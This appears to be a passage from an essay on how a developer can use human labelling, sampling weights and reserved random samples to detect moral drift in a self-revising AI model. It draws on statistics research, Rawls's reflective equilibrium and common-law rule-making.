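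### One confident error can upset the estimate

Selection by expected error works badly when the predictor assigns a very low probability of error to verdicts that are wrong. For example, a pool of one million verdicts might contain 10,000 of these, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection. About nine times in ten, people will judge none of them, and the estimate will be about 10,000 errors too low. About one time in ten, people will judge one of them. That case has a weight of 100,000, so it adds 100,000 errors to the estimate, or 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but the developer has only one.

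The developer can limit the damage by randomly choosing half of the cases that people will judge. With 1,000 labels for a million cases, every case then has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being chosen, and no weight exceeds 2,000. People would judge about five of the 10,000 confident errors, and each would add at most 2,000 to the estimate.

Even this may be too little for rare errors. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their model gave 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%. They labelled 2.5% of the transactions and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate, repeating the process 1,000 times. For three methods that targeted uncertain transactions, the intervals contained the true rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform selection,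 which gave every transaction the same chance of being labelled.

All three targeted methods already gave uniform selection half the weight, but that half alone would find only about three of the 223 frauds. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a sample contained none of the confidently missed frauds, the estimate came out too low and the interval too narrow. A moral error confined to a rare subject could mislead a developer in the same way, because a sample that missed the error would contain no sign of it.

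On the seven other datasets in the study, the intervals were reliable, but the researchers' targeted method was less precise than uniform selection on two of them. The researchers also tried retraining the predictor after every label. On three datasets, the first update tended to make predictions less accurate, and the method became more efficient when they stopped updating. It is therefore worth testing more frequent retraining on old labels before relying on it.

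### Mixing targeted and random selection

How much random selection to mix in depends on how good the uncertainty scores are. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated the share of Americans who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, using a Pew survey and a model that predicted each person's answer. When they trained the model on little data, its uncertainty scores were poor, and targeted selection gave less precise estimates than uniform selection with the same number of labels. The results also varied far more from one trial to the next.

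Their remedy blends the two rules:

chance of selection ∝ (targeted chance)^(1−ρ) × (uniform chance)^ρ.

The setting ρ blends two selection rules, with fully targeted selection at ρ = 0 and uniform selection at ρ = 1. The researchers first labelled an initial batch of cases, which counted towards the budget, and used it to estimate how large the predictor's mistakes were. They then assumed these estimates were wrong in the most damaging way that a set limit allowed, and chose the ρ that would do best in that case. With a small initial batch, ρ was high and selection was close to uniform, but ρ fell as the batch grew. In the survey experiments with different batch sizes, the blend did at least as well as both pure rules. It essentially never did worse than either in three tasks where people and GPT-4o labelled texts for political bias, politeness or misinformation.

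Someone must still choose the limit on how wrong the estimates might be, which determines how close selection stays to uniform. Li and colleagues set it from the data, and they warn that a poor choice can push selection too far either way. For moral drift, the multiplying formula also protects less well against confident errors than a simple average does. If a case's targeted chance is 1 in 100,000 and its uniform chance is 1 in 1,000, an even blend under the multiplying formula gives it about 1 in 10,000 before rescaling to fit the budget, while a simple average gives it about 1 in 2,000. The multiplying formula did best on the Biden survey, but the simple average may be the safer choice here.

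Other results favour choosing a large share of cases at random. Zrnic and Candès gave uniform selection half the weight by default. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran one of Zrnic and Candès's survey experiments with different weights and got slightly narrower intervals when selection was entirely uniform. On two more real datasets and one artificial one, uniform selection was as good as the half-and-half mixture and often better. These experiments still used predictions to fill in for missing labels, so they are evidence against targeting by uncertainty but not against the general estimator. Sfyraki and Wang also prove a result in favour of constant selection chances, but it covers only rules that ignore the content of the current case, so a good uncertainty score could still help.

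*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method that fits a smooth curve from a case's uncertainty score to its chance of selection, instead of fixing a mixture. OPAL chooses the curve that gives the lowest estimated variance within the budget. Because the curve is smooth, one odd score cannot give a case an extreme weight. OPAL also divides labels between two groups according to how hard each is to predict and how much it affects the final estimate.

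Ma and Candès tested OPAL on chest X-rays from 19,596 patients, about a fifth of them under 40, to compare how common an enlarged heart was in younger and older patients. OPAL's estimates were nearly as precise as those from three times as many randomly chosen labels without predictions. On breast cancer images, where the predictor missed many cases in the smaller group, choosing images to label in proportion to uncertainty did about as well as random labels alone, and OPAL did better. In simulations, the proportional rule often needed a lot of uniform selection mixed in, while OPAL needed little or none.

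A search for moral drift still needs a reserve, even with OPAL. OPAL's selection curve depends on the uncertainty score, so two equally confident verdicts in the same group have the same chance of selection even if one is right and the other is badly wrong. If most shared errors are confident, smoothing the curve will not help find them.

A poor predictor can also be worse than no predictor. In one of Ma and Candès's simulations, with a model trained on only 200 examples, the proportional rule and uniform selection both gave wider intervals with predictions than labeling randomly chosen cases did without them. The developer can guard against this by giving predictions a partial weight λ, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means giving them full weight. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the selection rule held fixed, the best λ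 reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value. Here ρ is the correlation between the estimate from human labels and the matching estimate from predictions, not the mixing setting above. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, and 0.3 leaves 91%. If the two estimates have similar variances, λ = 1 helps only when the correlation is above 0.5, and λ = ½ helps when it is above 0.25. A developer who has not yet tested the predictor would do better to start with ½.

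### Why the same weights can hurt training

After measuring the error rate, the developer will probably want to train the next version on the 1,000 labels. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) tested whether weights that improve measurement also improve training, and found that they do not always. Keeping the weights might therefore not help, even though it would make the training data represent the whole pool.

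They worked with N cases, from which an algorithm picks M to label, one at a time. If the algorithm picks the mth case with probability q from those still unlabelled, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1 ].

With uniform selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. A case that the algorithm was unusually likely to pick gets a weight below 1. Averaging the weighted errors gives an unbiased estimate of a fixed model's error on the whole pool, whereas the unweighted average overstates that error because the algorithm picks hard cases more often.

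For training, the results depended on the kind of model. The weights helped when the researchers fitted a straight line to data that did not lie on one, because a few unusual points can tilt the whole line. When they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, the weights made it slightly less accurate on new images. A flexible model tends to *overfit*, meaning it matches its training examples better than new ones, so its error on those examples looks too low. Selecting hard examples has the opposite effect, so the two biases partly cancelled until the weights removed the one caused by selection.

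Large language models are also flexible, so the result for neural networks is probably the better guide, although a small image classifier is very different from a model that judges moral cases. The 600/400 design gives another reason for caution. If the developer rescales the weights to average 1, each changed case counts as 0.033 and each unchanged case as 2.45. The 600 changed cases would together count as much as 20 ordinary ones, so the verdicts that people had just corrected would have almost no effect on training. Without weights, the model may instead learn too much from disputes that are rare in the pool. The developer could train models with the full weights, with no weights and with some weights in between, then compare them on labels that none of them has trained on.

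*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) gives an older, theoretical argument for weighting. It proves that weighted training eventually finds the best model in a given set, as long as every case has at least a fixed minimum chance of being selected. But halving that minimum doubles the possible error in the guarantee, and offsetting the increase takes four times as many cases. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use when selection chances are as small as those in a million-case pool.

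Weights correct for how the developer chose the cases, but not for the model having trained on them. The developer should therefore measure before training, and draw a fresh reserve in every round.

### Choices the mathematics leaves open

These formulas show how to estimate a chosen quantity precisely, but the developer still has to choose the quantity. An overall error rate weights each moral domain by its share of the pool. If cases about animals make up 2% of the unchanged cases, a reserve of 400 will include about eight of them. Even if people rejected none of those eight verdicts, the upper confidence limit on the error rate in that domain would be 31%. A minimum of 30 labels, again with no rejections, would lower the limit to about 10% but take 22 labels from other domains. Sampling weights keep the overall estimate unbiased when the developer sets such minimums. The developer still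 has to decide which domains need one, and choosing too few could leave parts of ethics almost unchecked.

Methods for sharing a budget among many domains are also incomplete. OPAL divides labels between two groups to make a single comparison more precise. For several comparisons, Ma and Candès suggest minimising a weighted sum of the variances, but someone has to supply the weights. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026), which combines information across related tasks, notes that the developer would have to decide how many labels to give each task and which cases to label within it.

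The calculations so far count a wrong verdict about pushing into a queue and a wrong verdict about abandoning a suicidal friend as one error each. If the developer gives case i a harm weight hᵢ and estimates total harm instead of the number of errors, the best chance of selecting that case becomes proportional to hᵢ multiplied by the expected size of the prediction's mistake. For a case with a harm weight of 50 and a 1% predicted chance of error, that expected size is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1. For a case with a harm weight of 1 and a 20% chance, it is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The first case should therefore be about twelve times as likely to go to people. This ratio depends heavily on the weight of 50, which is itself a moral judgment. If the self-revising model supplied that weight, an error in its judgment of severity would also affect which cases people check.

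The developer also needs a rule for when to halt the next revision, preferably written before the labels arrive. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 4%. The estimate in the example is 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1% to 5.0%. Because the interval includes 4%, the revision would go ahead under a rule that halts it only when the evidence shows the rate is above 4%, but not under a stricter rule that requires evidence that the rate is below 4%. If people kept rejecting 2% of the unchanged verdicts, the developer would need about 1,000 labels in the reserve, instead of 400, to satisfy the stricter rule. Collecting the extra labels is a fairly small burden when the next version will learn from whatever errors remain.

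Repeated checks make false alarms more likely under either rule. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 rounds. A developer who looks at the results while labels are still arriving has the same problem within a single round. Sfyraki and Wang prove an error bound that holds at every point in the process, so the developer could stop early without adding false alarms.

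An average error rate may also be the wrong trigger for halting the revision over the most serious cases. Each rejection in the reserve represents about 2,450 cases in the pool. If one of the eight rejections concerns advice that could lead to someone's death, and more people confirm the rejection, the developer could reasonably halt the revision and search for similar cases even if the overall error rate is well below the limit.

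## Which parts of ethics stay tied to human judgment?

Targeted selection sends people the cases on which a model's verdicts change or waver. Over many rounds, disputed subjects such as assisted dying accumulate many recent human labels, while subjects on which the model rarely changes its verdict, such as promise-keeping or cruelty for fun, get almost none. The model still trains on its own verdicts about these settled subjects, so what it has learned about them comes to depend mostly on its own past output. A developer can prevent this by reserving some human labels for settled cases, but it is debatable whether those labels are worth the money.

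### A domain that gets 1% of the labels

Suppose the pool of a million cases is split evenly between two domains, disputed cases about medicine and the end of life and settled cases about promises and cruelty. The new version changes its verdict on 20,000 cases, as in the running example, of which 19,800 are disputed and 200 are settled. If people judge a random thousand of the changed cases, about 990 labels go to the disputed domain and 10 to the settled one.

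Suppose also that people judged 1,000 cases in each domain before the first round, and that every later round has the same split. This is the position after 20 rounds:

| | Disputed domain | Settled domain |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels in total | 20,800 | 1,200 |
| Share collected before the first round | 5% | 83% |
| Average age of a label, in rounds | 10 | 18 |
| Labels from the last five rounds | 4,950 | 50 |
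| Rounds needed to collect another 1,000 | about 1 | 100 |

If a round takes three months, people will need 25 years to replace the original thousand labels in the settled domain. If the model also trains on 10,000 of its own verdicts per domain in each round, human labels make up 9% of the new examples in the disputed domain and 0.1% in the settled one.

As the first section explained, old labels are less informative about later versions. The ten new labels added each round help little because they all come from the 200 changed cases and provide no information about the other 499,800.

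Reserving 400 of the thousand labels for random unchanged cases corrects much of this, at least here. About 204 of those labels go to the settled domain because settled cases make up half the pool. However, a small domain would still get very few.

### Are labels on settled cases worth paying for?

There are two arguments for having people judge the cases where the model's verdicts are changing. The first is that a label on a settled case provides little information. If the developer is 99% sure that people will call it wrong to drown a kitten for fun, their answer provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The second is that if the model's verdicts on cruelty did start to change, people would then be shown those cases. The second argument is a good one, but it holds only if the developer keeps an early baseline and the fault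 shows up as a changed verdict.

The opposite view draws on *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971). Rawls, the political philosopher who named reflective equilibrium, tested principles of justice against people's most confident convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He called these convictions "provisional fixed points", which any theory of justice has to fit, although they too are open to revision. He thought people were much less sure how wealth and authority should be distributed, so he looked to the principles for guidance on those questions.

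According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls was willing to discard judgments that people make with hesitation. Selection by low confidence does nearly the reverse, since it sends people the cases where the model's confidence is low. People's hesitation and the model's low confidence will often coincide on hard cases.

A case can help test a principle even when almost everyone agrees on the answer. Suppose the developer wants a written principle that explains people's labels on 500 end-of-life cases. "Minimise suffering" fits 80% of the labels, and so does "respect the person's own wishes". The two principles rarely conflict, because most patients in these cases want whatever would reduce their suffering, and where they do conflict, people are divided. Now suppose someone painlessly kills a contented hermit in his sleep, and nobody will miss him.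 The first principle allows the killing because it causes no suffering, but almost everyone is sure it is wrong. The developer could have predicted that label, so it learns almost nothing about people from it, but it does learn that "minimise suffering" fails to explain a widely shared judgment.

Some of the settled cases used in such tests should be new, because a model may have memorised old labels. The number of new cases can be modest, since if people accept the model's verdicts on all of 300 new settled cases drawn at random, its error rate in that domain is probably below 1%.

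These labels also need to come from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Catherine Elgin's argument that beliefs can fit together well merely because someone has ignored whatever did not fit, so initial judgments have to connect them to something outside the set. Norman Daniels similarly argues that the background theories supporting a principle should not rest on the same judgments the principle is meant to explain. A self-revising model can easily fail both tests. If it interprets the principles and also supplies the "settled" verdicts used to check them, a close fit between the two is little evidence that either is right.

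Hesitant judgments can still have value. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right convictions who feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality. A rule that admits only confident judgments would exclude the ones most likely to correct his views.

### Objections to relying on confident judgments

Some philosophers doubt that confident judgments deserve this role. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Richard Brandt objected that there is no reason to think a belief is more credible because someone holds it firmly, so a person could end up with beliefs that are coherent but false. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that the usual version of the method would have to include even the judgment that people ought to kill at random, if someone calmly and sincerely held it.

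Peter Singer objects to relying on such judgments because of where they come from. Many people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but acceptable to save the same number of lives by diverting the trolley so that it kills one person. Singer argues that the first reaction is an evolved emotional response to close-range violence, which has been possible throughout human history, and that this origin gives it no moral weight. The encyclopedia also cites a study in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and expertise in the subject did not reduce the effect.

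Defenders reply that judgments are only the method's starting point. A person who accepts Singer's explanation can revise the footbridge judgment because of it. Critics answer that a method that accommodates every objection this way has almost no content.

For a developer, unreliable reactions are a bigger problem for labels on disputed cases, which targeted selection collects in large numbers. Singer's example is a hard dilemma, and in the studies of repeated judgments described earlier, people contradicted themselves most on hard cases. Prejudice is a bigger problem for labels on settled cases. Prejudiced people are often confident, and a question may look settled only because everyone who answered it shares the same prejudice. That is a good reason to keep fixed points provisional and ask a wide range of people about them, but a poor reason to replace them with the model's own verdicts.

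### Rules made from unusual cases

Courts have long made rules from whatever cases reach them. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a judge who settles a dispute also makes law, because later courts follow the reasons given. Many lawyers believe that a real dispute helps judges see what a rule will do. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that such a dispute often misleads them.

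Because a judge has to resolve one vivid case, that case tends to look more typical than it is. In 1999 the US Supreme Court ruled on expert testimony in a dispute over a failed tyre. The tyre was bald and had been poorly repaired several times, yet the expert blamed its design and manufacture. According to Schauer, the court designed its rule around bogus experts without any serious data on how common they were.

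Schauer adds two problems that build up over time. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time is usually a good rule, but judges who see mostly the other 1% will keep changing it. Some bad rules also survive because they are clear. People disfavoured by such a rule expect to lose, so their disputes rarely reach a court that could correct it.

Both problems can arise with targeted labels. Suppose a model follows the principle "keep your promises" in 100,000 cases, and people would agree with the result in 99,000 of them. People are asked to judge 200 of the 1,000 exceptions, and they reject the model's verdict in all 200. The developer then adds "unless keeping the promise would do more harm than good". This corrects 160 of the 200 cases, which looks like a success. But if the new clause corrects the same 80% of all 1,000 exceptions and wrongly excuses breaking the promise in 3% of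 the other 99,000 cases, total errors rise from 1,000 to 3,170. The second problem corresponds to the confident errors described earlier.

Emily Sherwin, another law professor, thinks courts have a partial remedy. In *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), she explains that judges look up earlier decisions and search for analogies before they rule. This usually shows them at least one other case in which the existing rule worked well. She doubts that analogies prove much in themselves, but thinks the search for them widens a judge's view, and she compares it to reflective equilibrium.

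A developer can copy this habit by testing each proposed change on cases that people have already judged. In the promise example, 200 random promise cases would include about six that the new exception gets wrong. The judged cases have to include ordinary ones, because if all the earlier labels came from targeted selection, the developer would be checking one set of exceptions against another.

Writing principles without looking at cases has its own risks. Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), argues that neither approach is better in general. Judges who decide single cases can miss effects on the whole system, while legislators who write general rules can miss important differences between individuals. Concrete detail can also help people reason. Rachlinski cites a logic puzzle that fewer than 25% of people solved when it was about letters and numbers, but 75% solved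 when it was about who in a bar was old enough to drink. Vivid cases can also influence general rules. Schauer and Zeckhauser, in *The Trouble with Cases* (2011), observe that officials who write rules in advance increasingly do so after notorious events that are often untypical.

Schauer's point about which cases reach a court applies to moral labels better than his point about the judge's psychology. A person who labels one case doesn't make a rule, and training combines thousands of labels, so a single vivid story has little influence. The psychological risk lies mainly with the developer's staff, who read the rejected cases and rewrite the principles. But they can ask for ordinary cases whenever they like, while a court has to wait for someone to sue.

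### Reusing labels that an earlier model chose

Human labels are expensive, so the developer will want to reuse them for later models. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) examine whether this works. They call a selection reusable if a model that didn't help choose the cases learns more from them than from the same number of random cases.

One of their experiments shows how reuse can fail. The cases lay along a line in four groups, and the correct label alternated from one group to the next. The two middle groups together contained 98% of the cases, and each outer group contained 1%. The first model could split the line at only one point, so it mostly selected cases for labeling near the middle, where the best split was. The second model could learn all four groups, but it received very few examples from the outer two. With small samples, it made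 more errors than when trained on random cases.

The researchers had already applied sampling weights, so on average the sample matched the whole pool. But a heavily weighted case from an outer group was still only one example. Van Tulder and Loog conclude that no selection can suit every later model, because any targeted method has to neglect some areas that a later model may need examples from.

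Reuse sometimes succeeded. On Arabic handwriting data, one type of model learned more from the selected cases than from random ones. On simulated lung cancer data, results often improved when the researchers removed the weights. All the models tested were simple classifiers, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown, but the reason for the effect does not depend on how large the model is.

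Suppose version 3 of a model gave inconsistent verdicts on end-of-life care, and people labelled thousands of such cases. Version 8, built on a new base model, handles those cases well but is too lenient towards parents who break promises to their children. The old labels will contain very little that could expose or correct this. Labels from the random reserve should stay useful for longer, because those cases weren't chosen to target any model's weaknesses. Developers would therefore benefit from recording how they chose each case and how likely it was to be selected.

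### Whose cases enter the pool?

Even a random draw can select only cases that are in the pool. If the pool comes from users' questions, it overrepresents people who use chatbots a lot. For example, if a tenth of users each ask 100 moral questions a year and the rest each ask five, the heavy users supply 69% of the cases. The developer can correct this by drawing users at random and taking one question from each, but that still leaves out people who ask a relative or a priest instead of a chatbot.

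Some of those with the most at stake may come up often, but nearly always in other people's questions. A daughter may ask whether she can sell her mother's house, but if her mother has advanced dementia, the mother won't give her own account. Young children, many prisoners and all animals are in a similar position.

The questions users ask also leave out settled matters, much as clear cases stay out of court, because people tend to ask when they are unsure. Someone who would never hurt a dog for fun has no reason to ask whether it is wrong, and someone who does it without a second thought is unlikely to ask either. A pool of real questions may therefore contain few of the cases that could serve as fixed points.

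Dilemmas written by a model have a similar gap. As described earlier, each scenario that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated sets two values against each other. This is a sensible way to find conflicts in a company's rules, but it would leave out plain cruelty, which has no value in its favor. The values also came from Claude's own conversations, so neither value in a scenario could be a concern that Claude never expressed.

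Recruiting a representative panel of raters does not solve this, because raters judge only the cases they are given. Home carers on the panel cannot correct the model's verdicts about home care if the pool has no cases about it. One remedy is to ask people for cases as well as verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of disadvantage in which the philosophers Wolff and de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provided services to them, then revised their theory in response. A developer could ask carers, tenants or former prisoners which situations a model ought to understand, and add those to the pool. The number of cases about each problem would depend on whom the developer interviewed, so it would not show how common the problem is.

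### What weights can and cannot repair

Sampling weights can correct a measurement without providing judgments on cases that nobody read. Suppose that in the two-domain example, people now judge 990 random cases from the disputed domain and 10 from the settled one. The model is wrong on 6% of disputed cases and 1% of settled ones, so its true error rate is 3.5%.

Weighting makes the estimate correct on average, but its standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for a thousand cases drawn at random from the whole pool. About nine times in ten, the settled sample will contain no errors, so the developer will record an error rate of zero for half the pool.

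Weights improve coverage even less in training. Each settled label has a weight of 50,000, so a single case about a broken lunch date may stand for 50,000 others in the total, but the model learns nothing from it about a promise to a dying parent. A case outside the pool has no chance of selection, so it cannot have a weight.

Better coverage takes more labels in the neglected domain, but this need not add much work. If the developer moved 90 labels per round from the disputed domain to randomly chosen settled cases, the settled domain would get 100 per round. The standard error of the overall estimate would fall from 1.6 points to about 0.6, and new labels would replace the domain's original thousand in 10 rounds instead of 100. People should also write the list of domains that get a minimum number of labels, because a model may leave out a subject that it does not treat as a moral question.
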